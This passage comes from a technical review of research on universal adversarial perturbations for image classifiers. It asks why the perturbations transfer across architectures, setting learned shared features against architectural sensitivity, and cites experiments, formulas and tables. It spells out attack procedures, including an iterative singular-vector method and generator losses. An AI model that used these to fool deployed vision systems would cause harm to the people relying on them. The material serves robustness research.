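| DenseNet121 | 62.9 / 47.1 | 57.2 / 55.7 | 43.1 / 26.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 65.7 / 41.9 | 59.5 / 58.3 | 44.8 / 26.2 |
| SENet18 | 53.2 / 49.0 | 54.8 / 63.8 | 38.6 / 29.8 |

The architecture part always did better on its own architecture than on the others, by 7 to 19 points. The gap was smallest for ResNet18 and SENet18, probably because SENet18 is a residual network with an extra module, so the "other" architectures for each include a close relative. The data part worked about equally well on all architectures, except that for ResNet18 and SENet18 it did better on the other architectures, which the team had used to compute it.

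The u column is the simplest evidence because it does not depend on the projections. When the data stayed the same and the architecture changed, the fooling rate fell by 4 to 24 points but remained above 40% in every case.

The comparison does not show that data explains most of the transfer, because all four architectures are convolutional and the method counts whatever works across all of them as an effect of data. If convolution makes networks sensitive to certain patterns, that sensitivity is counted as an effect of data too. Adding a transformer or a multilayer perceptron to the set would help to reveal this. The part attributed to architecture may also include learned features, because the experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that a network's structure influences what it learns.

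The separation is also incomplete. The team computed the data part starting from u, so d may still depend partly on the source architecture. The architecture part was 8 to 16 points less effective on new copies of its own architecture than on the copies used to compute u, so some noise remained in it. Subtracting 1.2 times the component along u, rather than the component itself, made the noise part even more specific to its own network, and the team acknowledges that the method may only approximate the true components. They trained every network for only 10 epochs and did not compare the parts with random noise of the same size. They also studied perturbations for individual images and left universal ones to future work.

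### Changing the training photographs and the categories

In most transfer experiments, the surrogate and target models are trained on the same images and categories, but a real attacker might know neither. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this overlap helps the attack.

The researchers downloaded about two million photographs from services such as Flickr and Google, using the names of ImageNet's categories. From these they prepared 25 classes, removed unsuitable images by hand, and trained surrogates to distinguish 2, 14 or 25 classes, with about 1,000 training photographs per class. They then trained a generator to turn random noise into perturbations that fooled a group of surrogates on all the training images. The attacker never used the target models, which were ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, VGG-13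 and MobileNet-V2. For comparison, the researchers also ran the attack with surrogates trained on the same ImageNet photographs and 1,000 categories as the targets.

The table shows how far the targets' accuracy fell, in percent. The test used six categories, including tanks, gorillas and koalas.

| Surrogates | 2 classes, downloaded photographs | 14 classes, downloaded photographs | 25 classes, downloaded photographs | 1,000 classes, ImageNet |
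|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

When the surrogate and target shared a dataset and categories, the attack looked 4 to 14 points stronger than with 25-class surrogates, an overestimate of 7% to 24%. Compared with two-class surrogates, the overestimate was 24 points, or 72%. Earlier transfer scores may be inflated by similar amounts, but Jalwana and colleagues did not repeat the earlier attacks under their own conditions.

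The 25-class surrogates also differed from the ImageNet ones in several ways at once. They were trained on different photographs, with fewer categories and far fewer images, and ten of their categories do not exist in ImageNet. The paper gives no perturbation budget for these attacks, so the rates can't be compared with those from other studies. Differences of a few points probably mean little, since one group of surrogates did better with 14 classes than with 25.

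The surrogates with 25 classes kept 81% to 93% of the effect of the ImageNet surrogates. Transfer evidently doesn't require the same images, or a surrogate trained on most of the target's categories. It may still require features learned from ordinary photographs, because the downloaded images are photographs like those in ImageNet. The surrogates and targets also came from the same architecture families, as with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

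Targets with more classes also lost more accuracy. In the reverse experiment, with ImageNet surrogates and targets trained on the downloaded photographs, accuracy fell by an average of 31.1% for two-class targets, 38.0% for 14-class targets and 49.9% for 25-class targets. Jalwana and colleagues think this is because the networks learn different internal representations. A simpler explanation that may contribute is that a large random change in the scores is less likely to change a label when there are few classes.

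*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reports that neural networks trained on different subsets of one dataset were often vulnerable to similar perturbations. The same was true of support vector machines, an older type of classifier without layers. Perturbations made for the neural networks had some effect on the support vector machines, but those made for the support vector machines transferred less well to the neural networks. This asymmetry would have no obvious explanation if both kinds of model had simply learned the same features from the data.

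### Removing the meaning of the labels

If researchers keep the images but shuffle the labels, a network can only memorise which label goes with which image. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, did this with a fully connected network on MNIST and trained it until it gave the assigned label for every training image. They then changed each pixel by ε in the direction that increased the network's loss, and measured how far accuracy fell on the training images. For small ε, the loss of accuracy followed a power law:

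adversarial error ≈ A × ε^B

The exponent B was 1.2. With this kind of attack, B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for linear, fully connected and convolutional networks trained on correctly labelled data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Cubuk and colleagues explain the similar exponents in three steps.

1. A label changes when the perturbation closes the gap between the highest score and the second highest.
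2. For small ε, the perturbation closes this gap in proportion to ε. The adversarial error is therefore the share of images whose gap lies below some multiple of ε.
3. If the scores behave like independent random numbers, the share of images with a gap below a small threshold grows in proportion to the threshold, so B should be about 1.

The gaps between the top scores followed much the same pattern when the scores were drawn at random as when they came from a network trained on ImageNet.

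So a network can be vulnerable to tiny perturbations without having learned anything about categories. But the exponent describes only how fast the error grows with ε, and the constant A can differ greatly between networks. On ImageNet the law held for ε below about 0.2 on the scale of 0 to 255, a fiftieth of the usual budget for universal perturbations. The experiment with shuffled labels measured only vulnerability, because the attacker used the network's own gradient, and Cubuk and colleagues did not test whether the perturbations transferred to a network trained on correct labels.

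The same paper compares architectures with the data and training held fixed. An automated search built 9,360 networks and trained each briefly on CIFAR-10, including on adversarial examples. Among those with more than 85% accuracy on clean images, accuracy under attack varied by 22 percentage points. Architecture therefore affects how vulnerable a network is, though these tests did not measure transfer either.

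A later experiment with shuffled labels, in *Multi-attacks* (2023), comes closer to universal perturbations because it uses one perturbation to push each image in a batch towards a label chosen for that image. A ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels was easier to attack this way than one trained on the correct labels, and a single perturbation could control more images at once. The attacker optimised each perturbation for a particular batch of 128 images on the network under attack, so this result is also evidence about the network's vulnerability rather than about transfer.

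Networks trained on random labels still learn about images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that this training aligns the principal components of the weights (the directions in which they vary most) with those of the data. In their experiments, networks first trained on random labels also learned a new task faster than networks starting from scratch, even after allowing for simple effects such as the scale of the weights.

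Two networks trained on similar photographs could therefore end up with similar filters even if their labels were unrelated. This resembles the alignment that BenShmuel found after a single training step. None of these studies tested the idea by computing a universal perturbation on a network trained with shuffled labels and adding it to the inputs of a network trained with correct ones. High transfer would show that the networks need not share any class features. Testing whether the architecture alone was responsible would also require training the surrogate on random images, because otherwise both networks would have learned from photographs.

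### Perturbations computed from early layers

If networks have similar elementary filters, an attacker should get good transfer by disturbing the early layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found a way to compute the pattern that disturbs a chosen layer most. Their method uses the layer's Jacobian J(x), a matrix that gives the change in each of the layer's outputs for a small change in each pixel of the image x. For a small pattern v,

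f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x) v

where f is the output of the layer. The method looks for the v that maximises the total disturbance over a batch of images:

maximise Σₓ ‖J(x) v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖∞ = 10

The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector of the Jacobian, where p refers to the norm that limits v, here ∞. A large q gives more weight to the units that change most. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10 and a batch of 64 images. For one layer of VGG-19, storing the full matrix would have taken about 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that needs only products with the matrix:

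1. Multiply the current pattern by the Jacobian of each image, which gives the predicted change in every unit.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply the result by the transposed Jacobians and add up over the images. This shows in which direction each pixel should move to disturb the layer more.
4. Set every pixel to +10 or −10 according to that direction, and repeat.

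Layers near the input worked best. On ResNet50, the pattern from the first convolutional layer had a fooling rate of 44% on the 50,000 validation images, compared with 34% to 35% for three deeper layers. On VGG-19, a pooling layer at the end of the second block gave 60%, and the layers of the third block gave 33% to 52%. The number of images had little effect, and 16 were enough for a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19.

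The patterns also transferred well to other networks. The pattern computed on VGG-19 changed 60% of labels on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet50, more than the patterns computed on those two networks themselves (52% and 44%). The pattern computed on ResNet50 changed 39% of labels on VGG-16 and 38% on VGG-19.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks learn to detect edges whatever their architecture, so adding many edge-like lines to an image is likely to disrupt the prediction. The VGG-19 pattern, which was the most effective, looks like a dense arrangement of edges, and several patterns resemble published pictures of what activates early units in GoogLeNet. This would explain transfer by low-level sensitivity, though one that comes from learned edge detectors.

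Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, averaged the activation maps in each of the first six layers of four ImageNet networks. They then compared VGG-16's averages with those of the other three, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images.

| Network compared with VGG-16 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
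|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Because the first layers were the most similar, the team trained a generator of universal perturbations with a loss that includes the first layer. The generator minimises

Loss = −0.7 × CE(x + v) − 0.3 × log ‖A₁(x + v)‖₂

CE is the surrogate's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct label, and A₁ is the average activation map of its first layer. The perturbation therefore has to make the surrogate predict wrongly and increase the activations in its first layer.

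With a budget of 10, the perturbation from ResNet-152 changed 86.2% of labels on VGG-16, 82.4% on VGG-19 and 76.0% on ResNet-18. Transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 was much weaker, at 36.3%. An earlier generator that used only the surrogate's final output reached 70.5% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 and 30.3% in the reverse direction.

The gain may not come from the first layer alone, since the two methods could differ in other ways. When Hashemi and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term and kept only the first-layer term, the perturbations changed an average of 7.0% of labels even on the surrogates, no more than random noise would. Strongly exciting a shared layer is therefore not enough, and the pattern has to excite it in a way that disrupts the later layers. The first-layer term may have failed because the easiest way to excite that layer on average is to change the brightness of broad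 areas, which hardly affects the label. Khrulkov and Oseledets succeeded with early layers, but they maximised the change in individual units rather than the size of an average.

The similarity between first layers also does not show that architecture made them similar, because all four networks had trained on ImageNet, which shaped their first-layer filters. The similarity index may also exaggerate what the networks have in common, because an average map from an early layer still looks much like the photograph. A first layer with random weights might therefore score well above zero too. Comparing the trained networks with untrained copies would show how much of the 0.57 to 0.94 similarity comes from training.

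### From convolutional networks to transformers

Transformers and convolutional networks can learn from the same photographs, so transfer between them is a better test of architecture's effect than transfer among convolutional networks. Nakka and Alahi (2025) tested this transfer in *NAT* with 41 ImageNet networks as targets. They trained each generator to disturb a single channel in a middle layer of VGG-16, with a perturbation budget of 10.

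The best-ranked generator changed an average of 84.0% of labels on 16 convolutional networks and 25.0% on seven transformers. Four older generator methods also changed fewer labels on the transformers, at most 18.9% compared with 59.2% to 71.5% on the convolutional networks. An attacker who could try ten generators on each image, and needed only one to work, would succeed on 93.9% of images for the convolutional networks and 44.9% for the transformers.

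These generators produce a new perturbation for every image, but the results probably apply to universal perturbations too. Nakka and Alahi found that two of the older generators, including the one by Nakka and Salzmann, added nearly the same circular texture to every photograph. With Nakka and Salzmann's generator, about 83% of the layer's 512 channels hardly changed, and the eight that changed most all responded to circles.

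The gap between 84% and 25% shows that learning from the same photographs does not guarantee transfer. Part of the gap may come from the study's design. Nakka and Alahi ranked their generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which probably favoured patterns that work on convolutional networks. They also used VGG-16 as their only surrogate. If transformers are harder to fool in general, a low rate on them would not mean that a convolutional surrogate is the wrong source.

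Patterns from transformers also help distinguish these possibilities. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, computed universal perturbations on seven convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and DeiT, and tested each pattern on the other eight networks. They used the singular-vector method at a budget of 10 and a sparse version that changes only 5% of the pixels, but by up to the full range of brightness. The percentages below average their published fooling rates by type of network.

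| Pattern from | Tested on | Ordinary pattern, budget 10 | Sparse pattern, 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Other convolutional networks | 24.4 | 61.1 |
| Convolutional network | Transformer | 17.9 | 25.6 |
| Transformer | Convolutional network | 18.3 | 62.1 |
| Transformer | The other transformer | 11.7 | 32.0 |

For the sparse patterns, the fooling rate depended far more on the target than on the source. Patterns from transformers fooled convolutional networks as often as patterns from other convolutional networks did, and about twice as often as they fooled the other transformer. The pattern from ViT changed 98.3% of labels on ResNet101 but only 52.5% on ViT itself. Many convolutional networks seem to react strongly to any structured pattern, as the DeiT3 result of Lee and colleagues also suggested. If transfer depended instead on similarity between source and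 target, the rates should be higher within each type of network than across types.

The pattern made from ViT also shows the influence of the source model's architecture. Its sparse dots form a nearly regular grid along the borders between the patches that ViT processes. The grid exploits these borders, which ResNets do not have, yet it fooled the ResNets more often.

The sparse results need caution because full-strength dots are easy to see and are not small perturbations in the usual sense. Randomly scattered dots might fool the ResNets almost as often, but the transfer results include no such baseline. At a budget of 10, which allows a fair comparison with other universal perturbations, all the averages are low. Two odd pairings, in which patterns from DenseNet161 and ResNet152 changed about 90% of InceptionV3's labels, raise the average between convolutional networks. Without them, that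 average is 21.1%, only about three percentage points above the average from convolutional networks to transformers.

Convolution alone also does not make a network vulnerable. EfficientNet-B3 is convolutional, but the sparse patterns from the other networks changed only 8.6% to 14.7% of its labels, fewer than they changed on either transformer. Some of this resistance is artificial, because Kuvshinova and colleagues padded patterns with zeros to fit larger inputs. A pattern made for images 224 pixels wide therefore covered only 56% of an EfficientNet-B3 image. But the pattern they computed on EfficientNet-B3, which needed no padding, also changed only 15.2% of its labels.

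They attribute the resistance to the design of EfficientNets, which engineers developed partly by automated search. Training may also explain it, because EfficientNets and DeiT usually train on more heavily altered copies of the photographs than ResNets and VGG networks do, and this may make them less sensitive to simple patterns. A convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same dataset have therefore often learned from different versions of its images. A fair comparison would train both with the same recipe.

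## Evidence that universal perturbations carry learned features

If perturbations transfer because different networks learned the same non-robust features, the perturbations must contain information about categories, and a new network should be able to learn from that information.

### Learning from mislabelled images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives this idea a precise form. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average of

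min over δ of y·f(x + δ)

is also above zero, where δ can be any change within the perturbation budget. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a faint texture has an average strength of +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each. The sign of the texture gives the right class about 98% of the time, and the average of y·f(x) is 0.02/√(0.02² + 0.01²), or about 0.89. An attacker who can change the strength by 0.03 lowers this average to about −0.45, so the texture now points to the wrong class on average. Training for accuracy alone still favours using the texture.

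Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks rely on such features:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a class t and compute a small perturbation that makes the network label the image t.
3. Add the perturbation to the image and replace the correct label with t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

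On CIFAR-10, the perturbations typically changed each pixel value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with nonsensical labels. In one version, the team picked the label t at random. In the other, t was always the next class in a fixed order, so every dog, for example, got the label "frog". The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Its second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine kinds of animal.

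| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, t chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, t always the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that training set, the visible content of every image is paired with the wrong label, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would label test photographs of dogs "frog" and score near zero. The accuracy of 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, must come from the perturbations. The random version is weaker evidence because a small perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible feature of class t, and a new network could learn from that. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, where 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs and accuracy may depend mostly on recognising dogs.

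In a related experiment, the team built training images that keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. They made each image by adjusting an unrelated photograph until it produced the same activations just before the network's output as an original training image. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 21.9% under attack. After ordinary training on the original images, accuracy under the same attack was 0%. Changing only the training data made a network more robust, so architecture cannot fully explain its vulnerability.

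### From learnability to transfer

In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images, whose perturbations all came from a ResNet-50. Some architectures scored higher than others on ordinary test photographs, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained versions of those architectures more often. This would be expected if transfer between networks depends on their learning the same non-robust features.

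Five architectures are a small sample, and similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results. A network with a similar structure might learn more easily from ResNet-50's perturbations and also react to them more strongly. This is more plausible because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found in their experiments that a network's structure influenced what it learned.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. This result, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss, supports the link between transfer and learned features. It also shows that adversarial examples can exist without useful class information, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other causes too. All of these perturbations were made for individual images. Ilyas and colleagues cite universal perturbations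 as further evidence for their account but did not repeat the experiment with them.

### The same experiment with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues did repeat it. They used targeted perturbations, which push images towards one chosen class, whereas an untargeted perturbation only has to change the label. Their main dataset, ImageNet-M10, has ten classes, such as birds, trucks and fungi, each made up of six ImageNet categories. They computed each universal perturbation on a ResNet-18 by lowering the average loss for the chosen class t:

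minimise the average over x of L(f(x + v), t), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Here f gives the network's scores and L is the usual training loss. The perturbations for single images came from the same kind of gradient method, so the main difference was whether one pattern had to work on many images. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, in percent. Guessing would give 10%.

| Dataset | Budget | Trained on per-image perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
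|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10 | Euclidean norm 6 | 74.5 | 23.2 |
| ImageNet-M10 | 8 per pixel value | 78.7 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm 1 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

Universal perturbations therefore contain some usable information about classes, but much less than perturbations for single images. The 23% accuracy is below the more than 30% reached by a ResNet-18 with fixed random filters, where only the part that uses the filters is trained. It is low enough that crude properties such as colour might account for much of it.

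Park and colleagues also checked whether the information came from visible features that the perturbations had slightly strengthened. They used the next-class method, which makes visible features point to the wrong label, and accuracy for the pixel budget fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. So probably some of the signal was visible, but not all of it.

In another check, they trained only a final layer on features from already trained networks. Features from the ResNet-18 used to make the perturbations gave 36.9%, those from another ResNet-18 with different starting weights 35.0%, those from a VGG16 26.4%, and those from an adversarially trained network 22.3%. The second ResNet-18's features thus captured the signal almost as well as the original's, while the VGG16's captured less of it. This is consistent with networks learning shared features whose form depends partly on architecture.

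### Why universality costs so much information

The new network's accuracy fell even when each perturbation was computed on only a few images. Park and colleagues measured 74.5% with one image per perturbation, 57.1% with two, 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32. Restricting the images to a single class or a single ImageNet category helped little, with accuracies of 23.9% and 27.1%.

The team suggests the reason is that a perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in different images. This seems likely, since a change that strengthens faint evidence for "bird" in one photograph may do nothing in another. The reason is probably not that two images have to share the perturbation budget, because the new network still reached 76.6% when the team halved the budget for single-image perturbations.

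The low score may have another cause. The team reused each universal perturbation across a batch of images, so a new network could learn to detect a few repeated patterns and ignore everything else. It would then do badly on ordinary photographs even if the patterns contained plenty of information about the class. Using more distinct perturbations raised accuracy only slightly, which counts against this explanation. But Park and colleagues found that perturbations for the same class tend to look alike even when optimised from different starting points, so adding more may not add much variety.

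The perturbations for single images also transferred better than universal ones for every class. The team counted how often the target models, another ResNet-18 and a VGG16, also gave the chosen label to images that fooled the surrogate. By this measure, universal perturbations rely less on shared class features than ordinary adversarial examples do.

### Visible shapes and tolerance to shifts

Universal perturbations nevertheless look more like their classes. Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares, each 80 pixels wide, from a perturbation and added each one separately to images to find which parts had the most effect. The squares that most often produced the chosen label were also those in which a person could most easily recognise the class, such as one containing a bird's head. For perturbations limited by Euclidean norm, they first scaled all the squares to the same norm, so the most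 effective squares were not simply the largest changes.

This is good evidence of learned class features, because convolution would not favour a bird's head before training. But when the budget limited each pixel instead, the less recognisable regions also contributed, because replacing them with copies of the most effective squares made the perturbation less successful.

Universal perturbations also continued to work after the team shifted them across the image, whereas perturbations for single images fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues explain why. Let T be a shift, and suppose that v works on most photographs, including the shifted photograph T(x). Shifting the whole perturbed image back gives

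T⁻¹(T(x) + v) = x + T⁻¹(v)

If the network gives an image x the same label after a shift T, then the universal pattern v shifted the opposite way, T⁻¹(v), must also work on x. This argument applies to any universal pattern on any network whose labels mostly stay the same under shifts, whether or not the pattern contains class features. Plain stripes would pass this test, so the test does little to show which explanation of transfer is right.

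### Patterns that outweigh the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, looked at the network's scores directly. Let z(a) be the list of 1,000 scores, or logits, that an ImageNet network gives to an input a, and z(b) the list for an input b. To find out which input contributes more when the two are added, they measured how closely each list matches the list for the sum:

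r(a) = cov( z(a), z(a + b) ) / ( σ(z(a)) × σ(z(a + b)) )

This is the Pearson correlation, where cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation over the 1,000 scores. It is 1 when the two lists have an exact increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The first test of the measure used VGG19 and 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. For 445 pairs, the sum of the two photographs got the same label as one of them, and in 96% of these cases, that photograph had the higher correlation. So the measure is a good guide to which input determines the label.

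They then added perturbations to a photograph. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, barely changed the scores, which had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the original photograph. When they added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the scores for the photograph was close to 0. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, though less strongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features in their own right, and that images act like noise added to them.

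By contrast, perturbations made for a single image produced scores on their own that hardly matched those of the perturbed image, even though they changed the image's label. Their effect arises only in combination with the image they were made for.

New networks learned much more about classes from these perturbations in the experiments of Park and colleagues, which is compatible with the correlation results because the two tests measure different things. The correlation measures how strongly a pattern activates the network it was made for, while the training experiment measures how much the pattern resembles evidence that also occurs in ordinary photographs. A pattern can produce a very high score for "sea lion" without looking much like a sea lion in a way that would help a new network recognise one.

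If images act like noise, the attacker should be able to use almost any photographs to compute a targeted pattern. Zhang and colleagues maximised the score of the chosen class on substitute photographs until it exceeded the highest other score by a fixed margin. At a budget of 10, patterns computed from ImageNet photographs gave the chosen label to 64.3% of ImageNet images, averaged over five networks and eight target classes. The share was 63.3% with COCO, 62.9% with Pascal VOC and 60.6% with Places365, a collection of scenes. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the substitute images have some influence. Photographs may be needed to make the pattern robust to the texture and contrast of real images.

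### Dominant labels

An untargeted universal perturbation often makes a network give most images the same few wrong labels, although its objective does not specify any. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so moving an image in many directions would put it in one of those regions.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on VGG16. Their universal perturbation changed 97.4% of labels, and the network classified 90.1% of all images as "brain coral". If the "brain coral" region were so large, random noise should often lead there too. But with random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels, the network classified only 0.1% of images as "brain coral".

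They also computed perturbations on images from only one class. The fooling rate fell only slightly, but the dominant label changed with the class they chose. Repeating the optimisation with the same class usually gave the same dominant label. A label's region stays the same whichever images the attacker uses, so its size cannot be the main reason that label dominates.

Their own explanation is that the perturbation outweighs the images it is added to. The network gives the perturbation alone a label, as it would any picture, and because the perturbation dominates, most of the perturbed images get that label too. As this explanation predicts, the scores for the perturbation alone and the average scores for the perturbed images ranked the classes in almost the same order. The fooling rate also rose during the optimisation as the response to the perturbed images became more similar to the response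 to the perturbation.

However, the images do not act entirely like noise. For each of five perturbations computed on VGG16, about 1,300 to 1,400 of the 50,000 validation images kept their label, and any two perturbations had more than 1,000 of these images in common. Random sets of that size would share about 35. Many of the images that kept their label had strong edges or repetitive content, so a photograph with enough texture can counteract the perturbation.

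Dominant labels are weaker evidence for learned class features than they appear. Any pattern that produces a strong response also produces a dominant label, even if the pattern has little to do with the category. The label "brain coral" suggests that this pattern resembles the category's winding texture, but unoptimised drawings of circles can also produce a dominant label.

### When the attacker chooses the label

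Targeted transfer is a stricter test of shared class features because the target model must output the label that the attacker chose on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this test with "sea lion" patterns computed on COCO photographs at a budget of 10. These patterns are data-free in the sense that they use no ImageNet images. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of images on which the pattern fooled the model, and the second is the percentage that the model labeled "sea lion".

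| Surrogate | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5 / 49.6 | 54.8 / 0.01 | 60.4 / 0.13 | 58.7 / 0.09 | 47.0 / 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3 / 0.02 | 75.5 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 0.17 | 48.8 / 0.14 | 34.9 / 0.34 |
| VGG16 | 53.7 / 0.03 | 41.3 / 0.02 | 93.6 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 13.7 | 36.7 / 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 53.7 / 0.02 | 39.8 / 0.02 | 83.4 / 44.5 | 92.5 / 75.6 | 35.4 / 0.01 |
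| ResNet152 | 54.5 / 0.03 | 42.4 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 1.63 | 55.1 / 1.05 | 80.5 / 70.2 |

On networks other than their surrogates, and excluding transfer between VGG16 and VGG19, the patterns fooled the networks on an average of 49% of images but made them label only 0.2% as "sea lion". In most of these pairings, the "sea lion" rate was no higher than the 0.1% expected if wrong labels were spread evenly over the 1,000 categories. Between VGG16 and VGG19, it was 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other.

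The patterns also disrupted other architectures, but their evidence for "sea lion" mostly did not carry over, even though all five networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs of sea lions. Closely related architectures shared much more of this evidence, which again suggests that a network's structure influences the features it learns.

The published transfer results cover only one target class, sea lions, and each pattern was computed on one surrogate network without the random resizing that improved untargeted transfer in later work. A pattern computed on several networks at once might contain more of what they all learned about sea lions. The low rates show that untargeted transfer did not require evidence for the target class to carry over, but they do not rule out that class evidence could.

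### Adversarially trained surrogates

If transfer depends on learned features, changing what the surrogate learns should change how well its perturbations transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and a small vision transformer as surrogates. For each of 2,000 ImageNet images, they computed an untargeted perturbation with a budget of 16. They tested the perturbations on eight larger networks, seven convolutional and one transformer. The table gives the target networks' average accuracy, in percent.

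| Surrogate training | Target training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.3 | 13.2 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 78.3 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 64.3 | 48.1 |

Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and the advantage was far larger against adversarially trained ones. The advantage also held when the surrogates were convolutional networks and the target was a transformer. The ordinary transformer target classified 83.8% of clean images correctly. Perturbations from the three ordinary convolutional surrogates reduced this to 52.4% on average, and those from their adversarially trained versions to 34.7%.

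Closely related pairs of networks were an exception. Perturbations made with an ordinarily trained EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of the larger, ordinarily trained EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, while those made with an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 reduced it only to 22.9%. The two DenseNets and the two transformers showed the same pattern. Ordinary training may therefore produce fragile features shared mainly within a family of architectures, while adversarial training may produce features shared by more families.

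To explain their results, Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied mainly on feather texture and parts of the background. They argue that perturbations that disturb whole object parts should affect many networks.

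That would directly support shared learned features, but a map of important pixels shows where a network is sensitive, not what it has learned there. Spatial frequency could also explain much of the result. Li and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks produce coarser perturbations, and Yin and colleagues had found that adversarial training leaves networks weak against coarse patterns. A coarse perturbation from one such network would then work well on another even if the two recognised ostriches differently. Training still matters under this explanation, but the networks share a sensitivity to certain frequencies, not the features they use as evidence for a class.

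The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because its attacks were untargeted and used a separate perturbation for each image. The attacks also had a budget of 16, while the networks were adversarially trained with a budget of 2, so the results show how such networks fail well outside the range they were trained to resist.

### How both accounts can be true

The dominance of universal perturbations suggests how the two accounts fit together. If a pattern v outweighs the image x on the target, the scores for the perturbed image are close to the scores for the pattern alone:

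z(x + v) ≈ z(v)

The target then labels the perturbed image with the highest-scoring category in z(v). This category differs from the original label for nearly every image, so an untargeted attack only needs the target to respond strongly to the perturbation. A targeted attack also needs the target to associate the perturbation with the same category as the surrogate does.

A strong response does not require shared class features. The checkerboard that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021 also harmed the performance of networks that do not classify whole images. It lowered the average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector from 37.0 to 18.3 and the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 segmentation network from 67.4 to 20.3. Across all these photographs, the checkerboard seems much more likely to mask evidence for the right objects than to add evidence for the wrong ones.

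The same pattern can also have both effects. The bird's head in a universal perturbation may push the surrogate and closely related networks towards "bird", while the texture around it disrupts less similar networks that do not recognise the head. Park and colleagues found that less recognisable regions still contribute under a pixel budget, which is consistent with this explanation. Most fooling rates do not distinguish the two effects, because they count any changed label.

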